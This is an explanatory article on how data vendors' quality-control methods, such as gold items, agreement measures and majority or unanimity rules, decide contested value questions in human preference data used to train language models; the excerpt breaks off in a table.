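# How Data Vendors' Quality Control Settles Value Questions in AI Training Data

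## How human judgments become training data

A data vendor recruits people to judge text, images or other material, checks their work and sells the results to developers of artificial intelligence. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these judgments to teach a model which of its possible answers people prefer. Some judgments concern facts or computer code, while others concern taste and value, such as how blunt an answer should be, which jokes go too far, or when a model should refuse a request. Careful people disagree about questions of taste and value, but the vendor still has a contract to deliver data of a stated quality. Its staff therefore test the workers, compare their answers and correct some of them, and in doing so they determine which answer to a disputed question reaches the model. It is less clear who has decided the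 question, since the developer approved the instructions and the workers gave the first judgments.

Little about this trade is public. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) counts the collection of such data among the most opaque parts of the field. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data together with the methods behind it. Outsiders have only a few measurements, workers' and vendors' own accounts, and calculations based on published rules.

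### What the client buys

The client, meaning the developer that orders the data, can ask for judgments in several forms. In a preference comparison, a rater (a person who gives the first judgment on an item) sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Often the rater also marks how much better it is, for example on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. An early project at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used an eight-point scale with no tie. According to Lambert, the developers still reduced each rating to a choice of one answer over the other before training.

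A rating is a score for a single answer, for example from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). A rubric is a checklist for one prompt, with a weight on each item. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calculates the reward by multiplying the answer's score on each item by the item's weight and adding up the results. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which covers medical and scientific questions, a language model drafted 7 to 20 items per prompt from a reference answer and marked each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

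Developers usually use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. For each comparison, training lowers −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where R is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. This raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers with higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that questions about the raters' role apply almost unchanged to those methods.

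### The satirical sermon

A user asks a chatbot for a satirical sermon that mocks a religious leader. One answer complies and the other declines. Raters judge the answers using written guidelines, which include a warning against gratuitous offence and a rule against refusing lawful creative requests, but nothing about which takes priority. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the answer that complies.

The example is invented, but disputes like it are familiar. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why raters disagree about which of two answers is better, found that they often disagree about refusals on safety grounds. It also attributed disagreements to vague prompts, matters of style and errors.

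The form of the data order already affects the outcome. A rubric might give five points for writing what the user asked for and three for avoiding gratuitous offence. If the sermon is gratuitously offensive, it still beats a refusal by five to three, and swapping the weights reverses the result. *Safe RLHF* (2023) used raters supplied by a data firm and had them rank answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A rater can then put the sermon first for helpfulness and the refusal first for harmlessness without having to choose between them, and the developers' training settings fix the trade-off.

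### From order to model

The sermon's path into training data begins when a client buys data from a vendor. Lambert describes a market in which vendors are short of capacity and favour clients with large budgets or influential names. Once client and vendor have a contract, they agree on the guidelines, which are often intricate and full of corner cases and priorities. A smaller contract, of about $500,000, might run for six weeks with a delivery every week. Both sides use the first weeks for calibration, and the client expects to discard a larger share of the early batches. A judgment on the sermon is therefore more likely to be discarded in the first week than in the fifth.

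*Safe RLHF* describes the later steps in unusual detail, though only for one research project and one unnamed local firm. The research team was the firm's client. Of about 200 candidates, 70 passed an entry test that required at least 90% accuracy against the researchers' answer keys. The firm's quality-control team reviewed the raters' finished batches by the researchers' standards. It also collected the raters' doubts and took them to the researchers, sometimes daily. The researchers then checked at least 10% of each reviewed batch and accepted the batch if agreement reached 90%. Two researchers had to approve a rejection. The team did not insist on full agreement, which they considered unrealistic, too expensive and likely to bring their own biases into the data.

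Commercial vendors can put more checks between rater and client. Their quality-control staff may score raters on gold items (test items with answers fixed in advance) and use agreement rules to keep, merge or discard judgments depending on how much raters agree. Reviewers approve, edit or reject a rater's finished work, auditors check a sample of it afterwards, and adjudicators pick the final label when raters split. An override occurs when someone with more authority replaces a rater's label. Language models now do part of this checking as automated reviewers. Labelbox's *Inside the data factory* (2024), a vendor's account of its own methods, describes most of these procedures. Labelbox calls the client "the ultimate judge" where no answer is clearly right, and it promises that clients pay only for data that meet the agreed level of quality.

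Whether a batch is accepted can depend on a value question even when nobody discusses it. Suppose a fifth of the comparisons in a batch resemble the sermon, each comparison has one rater's label, and the raters and client agree on everything else. Under the 90% rule from *Safe RLHF*, the client's checkers will agree with about 92% of the labels and accept the batch if they favour complying. If they favour declining, they will agree with about 88% and reject the same work. In either case, a small sample could fall on the other side of 90%.

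The training data depend on how the vendor reports the raters' split. If the vendor delivers every rater's choice, the reward model's loss on the sermon is lowest when σ of the score gap equals 0.6, which means a gap of about 0.41 in favour of complying. If the vendor delivers only the majority's choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Training then pushes the two scores apart until something else stops it, such as a penalty on large scores, so the model ends up with a firm preference where the raters had only a narrow one.

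### Error, wording and values

Raters may disagree about the sermon for different reasons. One is error or low effort, as when a rater clicks through without reading, is tired, or has forgotten the rule about creative requests. Another is ambiguous wording. Two raters may both read everything, but one takes "gratuitous" to mean more offensive than the joke needs, while the other takes it to mean offensive to believers at all. A clearer sentence in the guidelines might bring them to agree. A third reason is that the sermon raises a contested value question. Two raters may interpret the guidelines the same way and agree that the sermon is lawful and would hurt believers, but still choose differently because one gives more weight to free expression and the other to the hurt.

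Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make similar distinctions after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers who had worked on annotation. They add two problems that are less relevant here: items that lack the information a rater needs, and raters of the wrong kind, such as a language model where the client wanted human preferences. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) instead sorts variation by what the project should do with it. Variation from mistakes or unclear guidelines is noise to remove, and variation from personal beliefs is signal to record. Some apparent value differences come from raters who have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends that developers exclude such responses or give them less weight.

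In practice, the causes of disagreement overlap. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that ambiguous language can produce disagreement that follows raters' individual and group identities. A devout rater and a secular one may well read "gratuitous" differently because of what they value, and clarifying the word then favors one rater's values. The record of a choice also doesn't show why the rater made it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), researchers tracked how raters read the answers they compared, partly to separate differing opinions from low confidence and uneven quality. Raters who read less of an answer, an obvious sign of carelessness, did not disagree more. This finding comes from a single dataset, but it is evidence against the habit of treating disagreement as a symptom of haste.

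This is why quality control designed to catch errors can also affect which values the data reflects. Most checks compare one label with another, whether from a gold item, a second rater or a reviewer. In the sermon example, a careful rater from the 40% and a careless one who happened to click "decline" produce the same mismatch. A manager who assumes the mismatch is an error will retrain or remove both. Harvey and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others (2025) in which managers similarly treated all low agreement as error and rejected, without pay, large numbers of raters whose tasks were more likely ambiguous or impossible.

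They propose better instructions or a better set of labels to resolve disagreement over values, just as they do for ambiguity. For the sermon, a better instruction would have to specify whether causing offence is worse than refusing. This would end the disagreement in the data because whoever wrote the instruction would have answered the question.

### Measuring agreement

The plainest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which raters give the same label. It flatters them when one label is common, because they will often coincide by luck. Chance-corrected measures allow for this. A widely used one is Krippendorff's alpha, after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff:

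α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is the amount that would occur if the labels were matched to items at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a value below 0 means that raters systematically lean in opposite directions.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two raters, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1. They agree on six, so observed disagreement is 0.40. Their twenty labels comprise fourteen 0s and six 1s, and two labels picked at random from that pool differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.442, or about 0.095, which means that their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

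By convention, researchers treat data with an alpha of 0.80 or more as reliable, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80, and distrust anything lower. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) cautions that such thresholds are not universally accepted. Alpha also depends on how the analyst counts small disagreements. In an example from *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five people rated news articles on a four-step scale. Alpha was 0.76 when small differences counted for less than large ones and 0.48 when all differences counted equally.

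Labelbox uses the same cut-offs. It suggests that an alpha under 0.67 means that raters are applying the scheme inconsistently, that the scheme is flawed or that the data are skewed. It doesn't list real differences in values, which can also produce an alpha that low. In a large batch made up only of sermons, two random raters disagree 48% of the time, the same rate expected by chance, so alpha is zero. In a more realistic batch, raters agree perfectly on the ordinary comparisons, with the two labels equally common, and split 60 to 40 on the contested ones. If a fifth of the items are contested, alpha is about 0.81 and the batch looks reliable. If 35% are contested, alpha falls to about 0.66, below the lower threshold, even though no rater has made a mistake.

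The measure rests on the premise that raters are interchangeable. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to agreement measures for that text-analysis program, Krippendorff groups "uncommon prejudices" with unequal qualifications and ambiguous instructions as irrelevant influences on the data. That is reasonable when the task is to count topics in newspapers. But Coyne considers agreement measures out of place when raters are supposed to represent a population's views, since there is no reason to expect such people to agree.

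Krippendorff warns that coders who discuss the instructions, or settle doubts by consensus, reach deceptively high agreement. Yet Labelbox's remedies for inconsistent work include calibration sessions and discussion among raters. If alpha, Krippendorff's measure of agreement, rises after such a session, the raters may now understand the guidelines, or those in the minority may just as easily have learned to answer like the majority.

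Asking the same rater again some weeks later would help separate these cases. Raters who choose at random, favoring compliance 60% of the time, would repeat their own answer to the sermon only 52% of the time, while raters with settled views would nearly always repeat it. By a count that Harvey and colleagues cite, only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive reported such a measurement.

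### The replacement test

Everyone along the route has some influence on the sermon's label, so influence alone doesn't show who decides it. A stricter test is to replace one party with another who is equally careful but weighs the values differently, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the label changes. If it does, the original party's values decided the label.

Whether replacing one person would change a label depends on how the labels are checked. If one rater's label goes unchecked, a new rater can reverse it. If three raters vote, replacing one with someone of the opposite view changes the result only when the other two split, which happens 48% of the time on the sermon. An adjudicator with the final say decides only the items that the raters don't settle among themselves. A client who samples a tenth of each batch never sees most of the labels, so a different checker at the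 client could change those only by rejecting the batch or sending the vendor a new instruction. Whoever wrote the guidelines could have settled the sermon for everyone by ranking the two rules, but left them unranked, so the people applying the rules have to decide.

More than one party can pass the test on the same item, for example when a rater's choice determines whether an adjudicator sees that item. Outsiders can rarely run the test on a working vendor. The closest substitutes are experiments that give the same items to different raters or checkers, and calculations from the rules that vendors and clients publish.

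## Gold items and who chooses their answers

A rater's first check is often a set of gold items, which vendors also call benchmarks, test questions or evaluation tasks. They look like ordinary work, and a rater's score on them determines whether they can join a project, stay on it and have their earlier labels counted. If the satirical sermon becomes a gold item with "comply" as its answer, every rater who would decline loses a point, however carefully they read the guidelines. When a rater loses enough points, the project loses all their other judgments too, so whoever writes a gold answer affects far more than one label. It is harder to establish how often vendors put questions like the sermon into their gold sets.

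### From project data to pass mark

Appen, a large data vendor, publishes its procedure for customers. According to its *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, the person running a job selects items from the project's own data, enters the correct answer to each and writes a reason for it. Some items form a quiz that raters must pass before they start, and others appear at intervals among the ordinary items afterwards. The person running the job also sets a minimum accuracy. Under Appen's *Guide To: Test Question Settings*, a rater who falls below it must leave the job, and Appen disregards all of that rater's answers. Masakhane's *Annotation Quality Control*, a playbook from a network of researchers on African languages, instead advises projects to review a failed rater's earlier work and exclude it only if necessary.

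The test works only if raters can't spot it. Otherwise they could take care on the gold items and rush the rest. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 gold items per job because each rater sees a given item only once. Scale AI, another large vendor, lets customers remove low scorers automatically, and its *Improve Quality with Training & Evaluation Tasks* describes raters as "secretly graded". Published figures on removals are rare, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gives some for *Community Alignment*, a preference dataset built with a vendor. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in the project's training phase, and the project removed more than 350 raters who failed multiple quality or performance checks.

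Gold items also train raters. In an Appen job, a rater who misses an item sees the correct answer and the written reason for it, unless the person running the job hides the answers. Raters can object by marking the item as unfair. Staff then see what share of raters missed or contested it, and they can change the answer, disable the item, or click "Pass Review" to record that it is valid despite the complaints. If they change or disable it, the software recalculates everyone's score, and raters who had failed because of that item can return.

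Appen's *How to: Monitoring Test Questions* gives an example in which the gold answer for a tweet was "neutral" but every rater chose "negative", and it advises correcting the gold answer. Unanimous disagreement is easy to interpret, but 40% of raters would get the sermon item wrong if its gold answer were "comply". The person running the job could attribute that figure to a bad item, a vague instruction or a large group of raters who need retraining.

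For somewhat subjective items, Appen suggests accepting more than one answer, such as "slightly positive" and "highly positive" for a cheerful tweet. This works on a scale with several steps because the remaining answers still count as wrong. A choice between complying and declining has only two answers, so if both were accepted, no annotator could get the item wrong.

### Three sources of answers

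A client's researchers can set the answers themselves. Scale AI's *Calibration Workflow* requires a customer to begin with a trial batch, ideally of around 20 items. The customer grades the raters' attempts and can turn the completed tasks into training and evaluation items. *Safe RLHF* similarly used answer keys from its own researchers, as did the project behind *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models. The PLLuM project hired outside raters through a contractor, tested applicants on 100 gold items and kept only those who agreed with its experts' labels often enough. Mercor, a vendor that supplies expert raters, recommends "golden tasks" partly to align the client's internal team, whose members may disagree with each other.

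The vendor's quality-control staff can also write the answers. Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) describes this as the company's usual method at the time. These staff know the typical mistakes, but they learn the client's priorities from the guidelines and from any questions the client has answered. If the guidelines leave two rules unranked, as they do for the sermon, the staff have to rank them to write a gold answer.

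The third source of gold answers is agreement among trusted raters. Staff choose whose agreement counts, though they don't write the answers themselves. If a vendor picks its trusted raters by their scores on older gold items, the people who wrote those items influence the new ones. In a system it built for OpenAI in 2019, Scale took its gold answers from such agreement and used labels from OpenAI's researchers as a separate check.

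### Scale AI's 2019 system for OpenAI

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes an early use of reinforcement learning from human feedback on text. Raters saw four continuations of a passage from a book and picked the most "positive and happy" one or, in a separate task, the most "vividly descriptive". In two other tasks they picked the best of four summaries. OpenAI taught Scale the tasks with short instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labelled. The instructions contained at least one value judgment: raters on the positive-mood task were to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, whatever its mood, though the instructions did not define "offensive".

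OpenAI wanted to train its model while the raters were still working, so it needed each label within 30 minutes, at about 5,000 labels an hour. Scale normally sent an item to several people and held finished batches until it had enough information about the raters' accuracy, but it could do neither at this speed. Instead, Scale sent OpenAI each label after one person had given it, and had to use gold items to replace much of the missing quality control.

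Scale's quality team could not write the gold items by hand. OpenAI's researchers wanted to start new experiments without waiting for Scale's staff, and the tasks were so ambiguous that staff struggled to find items with a clear answer. Scale therefore automated the job. Its system took a small part of each new project and gave each item to several of the company's most trusted raters. If nearly all of them chose the same response, the item became gold with that response as its answer. Scale opened the project to its wider workforce only when it had enough gold items.

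At first the system served gold items at a fixed rate, so it was slow to detect when a good rater had a bad day. Scale changed it to serve more of them as soon as a rater's quality seemed to dip. Scale's quality team audited raters whose scores were close to the cutoff, looking for good raters the system was about to exclude and poor ones it was letting through. Raters also labelled a sample that OpenAI's researchers had already labelled. Scale scheduled a daily comparison of the two sets of labels and set an alert for when the raters' quality fell too low. Other alerts covered agreement between raters, output per hour and average time per task.

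In the descriptiveness task, the gold items at first rewarded a preference for length that OpenAI had not asked for. OpenAI had told raters to consider both the amount and the vividness of physical detail, but the longest of the four options was very often the right one. A rater who always picked the longest could pass the gold items and earn more than one who read all four. Scale noticed the problem when an audit showed lower quality and raters began to spend less time on each task. It then added gold items in which the longest option was wrong and gave them extra weight.

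Other problems lasted longer. The gold items came from OpenAI's original model, so they began to look different from the live items as training changed the model's writing. By the time the system identified a poor rater, OpenAI might already have trained on some of that person's labels. When judging summaries, raters preferred text copied from the source even to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were mainly checking for copying because it was quick, and acknowledged that quality control had not caught this. Gold items taken from raters' consensus are poorly suited to catching a habit that the trusted raters share.

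The 2019 arrangement is no longer in use. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) explains that by June 2026, language models tuned on a calibration set of ideal examples were checking each judgment.

### Why mined gold tends to avoid disputes

Scale AI noted that its method makes clear items more likely than ambiguous ones to become gold, because trusted raters agree on them more readily. As a result, the gold set doesn't resemble the project as a whole. Scale was content with this because it wanted to remove malicious and unqualified raters while leaving room for personal preference. This counts against the idea that gold items settle value questions, because if the sermon never becomes gold, a rater can hold either view of it and still pass.

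The results of the OpenAI project fit that account. Two researchers labelled 100 of the items that five different raters had already answered. Pairs of raters had picked the same best continuation for mood only 38% of the time, against 25% by chance. If the filter had imposed a single taste, the raters should have agreed more often. The two researchers agreed with each other 62% of the time, perhaps because they took more care, or because people who design a task together share an idea of it. On summaries of Reddit posts, raters agreed with one another 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38%. That gap is not much larger than the margin of error, but it suggests the raters had developed a standard of their own.

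Some academic projects deliberately avoid disputed items. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) took its hidden checks only from posts that raters from every country in the study had agreed on. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a proposal for documenting how projects collect labels, gives an example in which researchers planted five checks in each batch of 40 questions: two tweets they expected nobody to dispute, one attention check, and two repeated questions. They dropped any batch with two or more wrong answers on these checks, which removed 12% of their data.

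Mining by consensus keeps disputed items from becoming gold only if the panel is large and varied enough. Potato, a free labelling program, offers the method as a setting, and an example in its documentation makes an item gold when three raters agree unanimously. Raters split 60 to 40 on the sermon, so three picked at random will all agree 28% of the time, and in almost a quarter of those cases they will agree on declining. An item that 95% of raters answer correctly becomes gold about 86% of the time. That makes it about three times as likely to become gold as the sermon, but many disputed items still get in. If the trusted raters are more alike than the rest and 90% of them would comply, the sermon becomes gold 73% of the time.

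### The golden-questions experiments

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of what gold items should look like. In its model, a company hires a rater but cannot observe the rater's effort. The company estimates that effort only from the rater's answers to n gold items, and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. In one version, the rater judges an item properly with probability θ, choosing each answer as often as the population of committed raters would, and otherwise flips a coin.

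If effort were fixed, the risk of misjudging a rater would fall exponentially as the company added gold items. But a rater who passes comfortably can save effort and still pass, so raters drift towards the cutoff, where misjudgements are most common. As a result, the company's loss, compared with an ideal contract that let it control effort directly, shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items. Going from 10 gold items to 100 reduces the loss by a factor of about 4.5.

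The theory implies that a gold item should have a highly certain answer and the same format as ordinary work. Suppose a company ignores the first requirement and tests raters on several items like the sermon that split the population 60 to 40 in favour of complying. Under the model, the probability of a "comply" answer is 0.5 + 0.1θ. A careful rater who declines every time gets an estimated θ of 0, the same score as someone who never reads the items. A rater who complies every time gets the maximum of 1, whether they read carefully or click without looking.

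Liu and colleagues used a reward model to find suitable items. The model scores both answers, and the scores imply a probability p that people prefer the first. The certainty of an item is 2 × |p − ½|, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1. The company takes the items with the highest values. Among the most certain tenth of items, the reward model's choice matched the existing label more than 90% of the time on most of six preference datasets. Liu and colleagues' examples of unsuitable items are pairs of answers about the history of the bed, a device to help an elderly person, and tips for attending a seminar, where neither answer is clearly better.

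But a reward model's confidence can be misleading. A model trained only on majority choices may be very confident about the sermon even though raters were divided, and the sermon would then be selected as an ideal gold item. The paper suggests having human experts filter the candidates, which leaves staff to recognise a dispute that the scores don't show.

The experiment used 90 people recruited on Prolific, a site that supplies research participants. For each of nine prompts, on subjects such as smuggling weapons or humiliating a former partner online, they judged which of two answers was safer. Two of the prompts were gold items, and people's choices on them determined a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold items looked like the other seven prompts. The other 45 saw the same gold items with an added sentence telling them which answer to select.

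With disguised gold items, people who got both right scored 92.2% on the other seven questions, and those who missed at least one scored 81.1%. With the obvious instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised items separated the groups by 11 points rather than 7, but that 4-point improvement is less than a third of a question out of seven. The scores measure agreement with the dataset's earlier labels, and the researchers had chosen all nine questions because reward models were confident about them. The experiment therefore supports using clear, well-hidden gold items to test effort on questions of harm that few people would dispute. It did not test what happens to raters when a gold item is contested.

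Even a set of clear items can push raters in one direction if the same answer is usually right. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), from eBay and the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower, tested this in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*. They had 255 workers judge whether products matched a shopper's search. "Not matching" was correct for 83% of the results. The researchers made five sets of training questions in which that answer was correct between 8% and 84% of the time. Workers had to get through 20 training questions first, then got five more for every 20 results, with an explanation whenever they made a mistake.

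Workers picked up the mix of answers in training and applied it. As the share of "not matching" answers in the training questions rose from 8% to 84%, the share of non-matching results that workers labelled correctly rose from 70% to 83%. Majority votes were most accurate, at 87.7%, when "matching" and "not matching" were about equally common in training. When the training mix resembled the real one, accuracy was 85%, barely better than answering "not matching" every time. Only 17 to 37 workers passed the training in each group, and judging a search result has a more definite right answer than judging a sermon. Still, a similar effect is plausible for value questions. In both of the gold items that Liu and colleagues used, the safer response was the one that discouraged the user. A rater who saw fifty such items might well start to favour refusals, including the sermon.

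### When staff write answers to contested questions

Gold items settle value questions when somebody writes answers to disputed cases and scores raters on them. The clearest documented example comes from a client, Meta, whose paper on its chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), describes how it selected raters. One test had 42 questions, some of them on Meta's guidelines for sensitive topics, and applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. Another had 31 questions that asked applicants to grade and rank answers. Meta first collected responses from its own team members, and applicants passed if they agreed with the team's preferences on more than 26 questions.

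That is a demanding standard for preferences. An applicant with a 90% chance of agreeing with the team on each question would pass about 81% of the time, while one with an 80% chance would pass about 23% of the time. If many of the questions were easy, applicants' values would have made less difference to who passed.

Language models can supply the answers as well. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for testing models, rather than training them, in which native speakers of 14 languages judged whether answers on public issues expressed appropriate values. When the researchers had a language model simulate people from ten national backgrounds, some pairs of simulated judges agreed less than 70% of the time. Yet a fifth of the benchmark's items served as gold because three language models had all called them inappropriate. The researchers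 considered a language's annotation satisfactory if its native speakers matched the models' verdict on more than 95% of these items. With 70 such items, an annotator could disagree with the models on only three. The gold items were probably mostly flagrant cases, but native speakers who disagreed with all three models would have looked like poor annotators.

Neither Scale nor Appen describes its own staff writing a gold answer for a disputed case like the sermon, but their tools would allow it. Appen's tool accepts any answer the person running the job enters, and Scale's lets a user turn any audited task into a test.

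A hypothetical calculation shows how much a few contested items could matter. Suppose 20% of raters hold the minority view on some value question. A ten-item test has eight uncontested items, which all raters answer correctly 95% of the time, and two contested items whose gold answer is the majority's. Raters with the majority view match that answer 90% of the time, and raters with the minority view match it 10% of the time.

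| Pass mark | Majority-view raters who pass | Minority-view raters who pass | Minority share after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 10 | 98.2% | 71.7% | 15.4% |
| 9 out of 10 | 88.3% | 12.9% | 3.5% |

With a pass mark of 8, a rater who misses both contested items can still pass by answering the other eight correctly, which happens 66% of the time. With a pass mark of 9, that rater always fails. Raising the pass mark from 8 to 9 therefore removes most of the people who hold the minority view, even if the change is meant only to screen out careless raters. Without the contested items, their share would stay at 20% whatever the pass mark.

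The same test applied to the sermon shows the influence of whoever writes the gold answers. If the answers favour complying and the pass mark is 9, the share of raters who favour complying will rise from 60% before the test to 91% among those who pass. If an equally careful author writes the opposite answers, 82% of those who pass will favour declining, reversing the original majority. A pass mark of 8 has a much weaker effect. Even with gold answers that favour declining, 52% of the raters who pass will still favour complying.

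Longer tests reduce the role of luck, so they screen out raters with the minority view more reliably. If the first example had 100 items in the same proportions and a pass mark of 80%, nearly every rater with the majority view would pass, but only about a quarter of those with the minority view would. The minority's share would fall to about 6%, compared with 15.4% on the ten-item version. Gold items that keep arriving during the work have a similar effect, as long as raters keep answering according to their own views. But raters who have seen the official answer and the reason for it may start giving that answer. Those with the minority view would then keep their jobs, but their view would still disappear from the labels.

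An author who wanted to keep contested items without favouring a side could key one item to each view. This would preserve the mix of raters, but with a pass mark of 9, 37% of careful raters on either side would fail. *ARTICLE* (2024), a method for subjective tasks, instead estimates quality from how consistent a rater's own judgments are, so raters with unusual but steady views can be kept. Its weakness is that it can also give a high score to a rater who always picks the longest answer, because that rater is perfectly consistent.

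*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a dataset of judgments about harm in AI-generated images, flagged raters for human review if they failed attention checks or chose "not harmful" unusually often, since careless raters who did the latter might pass the other checks. Reviewers decided whether to keep each rater's data by looking at how long the rater had taken, what comments they had left and whether their wrong answers were reasonable. A thoughtful comment could persuade a reviewer to keep the data, but if a rater sincerely found few images harmful and left no comments, the decision depended on the reviewer's guess about why they had chosen "not harmful" so often.

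## Agreement rules and the judgments they discard

Agreement rules compare raters with one another rather than with a gold answer, so nobody has to answer the sermon question before work begins. Someone still has to choose how many people judge each item, how many must agree, and what to do with dissenting judgments. For factual items, these choices mostly affect the error rate. If each rater has an 80% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. On a contested value question, adding raters likewise makes the more common answer more likely to win, even though there is no error to correct.

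### Majority and unanimity

Under majority vote, three raters judge the sermon independently, and the answer with at least two votes becomes the label. All three choose "comply" 21.6% of the time and exactly two do so 43.2% of the time, so "comply" wins 64.8% of the time. Across a large batch of similar items, the labels split about 65 to 35, close to the raters' own 60 to 40.

The label on any single item is much less dependable. If two vendors each ask three raters about the same sermon, their labels will match only 54% of the time. A client who receives only the winning label also can't tell a 2–1 vote from a 3–0 vote, and 72% of these votes are 2–1. Adding raters improves dependability slowly. A majority of five picks "comply" 68% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 65 raters.

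A stricter rule keeps an item only if all its raters agree. With three raters, the sermon survives 28% of the time, the same rate as when unanimous raters supplied the gold items. Raters split 60/40 in favour of complying, but the surviving labels split 77/23, and with five raters they would split 88/12. The rule also reduces the share of contested items. If a fifth of a batch is as contested as the sermon and raters agree on everything else, contested items make up only 6.5% of what remains.

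Whoever sets these thresholds doesn't need an opinion about the sermon. The rules favour whichever view is more common among the people the vendor recruited, so if 60% of them would rather decline, every figure above reverses. Who the vendor recruits matters more under a unanimity rule than under a majority vote.

### Extra raters when the first ones split

Vendors can save money by asking for a third opinion only when they need one. At Appen, the person running the job sets a minimum and maximum number of judgments and a rule for stopping. Appen recommends a minimum of two judgments and a maximum of three to five. In its example, raters classify animals, and the job stops when two answers match.

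On the sermon, stopping once two raters agree gives the same result as a majority of three, because a third rater can't overturn them. It uses about 2.5 raters per item instead of three. But 52% of the sermons stop after two answers, and their records show no dissent even if a third rater would have disagreed.

Appen also offers a version that weights each answer by the rater's "trust score", which comes from gold items, so a bias in the gold answers carries over into votes on ordinary items. In Appen's example, a job stops collecting judgments on an item once confidence in an answer reaches 65%, and the raters' scores are 66.67 and 100. Suppose the gold answers favoured complying, so that raters who would decline have the lower score and the others have the higher one. Two raters who would comply can then outvote one who would decline, with 75% confidence. Two who would decline reach only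 57% against one who would comply, so the software collects another judgment. With a maximum of five judgments, "comply" wins 72% of the time instead of 65%, and about 5% of the items end in a weighted tie.

Another common method keeps adding raters until one answer leads by a set margin. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021), in *Full Characterization of Adaptively Strong Majority Voting in Crowdsourcing*, note that practitioners use it widely but choose the margin by rule of thumb. If p is the share of raters who would comply, q the share who would decline and d the margin, "comply" wins with probability pᵈ ÷ (pᵈ + qᵈ). When p is 60%, a margin of three gives 77%, the same as requiring three raters to be unanimous. Unlike the unanimity rule, this method discards no sermons, but each one needs about eight raters on average, compared with just over three for an item on which 95% agree. The client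 pays more for contested items and still gets a single answer to each.

Quality control can also remove dissent before anyone expresses it. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which raters will disagree with the majority on an item, so that a platform can cancel those assignments in advance. In simulations on two collections of labelled images, the method cut repeated judgments by 35% and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels. The model based its predictions on how ambiguous an image was, how raters differed and how long they had been working. For questions such as whether a figure in the road is a pedestrian, this looks sensible. If a platform used the method on the sermon, it would stop sending the item to people likely to decline, and no one could later tell that they had been a large minority.

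### The HelpSteer rules

The chipmaker NVIDIA has published unusually exact rules for its HelpSteer datasets, which it uses to train reward models. Scale AI was NVIDIA's main vendor for them. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules for the second dataset. Three raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and two more joined if those scores differed by more than two points. The project kept only the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped a pair of answers if the remaining helpfulness scores for either one still differed by more than two points. That last step removed about 10% of the samples.

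Scale AI reviewed each annotation at least twice and removed the work of raters it considered "untrusted" or who consistently agreed too little with others. In total, Scale AI and NVIDIA's researchers excluded about half of all annotations. The researchers acknowledged that some disagreements could come from individual preferences rather than misunderstandings, and described the two-point limit as a balance between keeping data and reducing noise.

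The same raters also compared the two answers directly, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). NVIDIA left out a tie option so that raters would look closely at small differences. It then averaged the three most similar ratings and rounded the result to a whole number. If those three ratings spanned more than two points, NVIDIA dropped the task, which removed 10% of the tasks. For example, ratings of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the task would be dropped. A further 22% of the samples averaged out to zero, and NVIDIA left those out of training as well.

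Together, these two filters amount to a unanimity rule, because a pair can reach training only if all three remaining ratings favour the same answer. The scale has no zero, so raters who favour different answers are at least two points apart, and exactly two apart only if both preferences are slight. If all three preferences are slight but split, they average a third of a point in one direction or the other, which rounds to zero, and the filters discard the pair. They also discard any other split, because it spans more than two points.

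How this affects the sermon depends on the number of raters. The table assumes that everyone states their preference with the same strength.

| Raters on the sermon | Chance that it drops out | Share of kept labels that favour complying |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72% | 77% |
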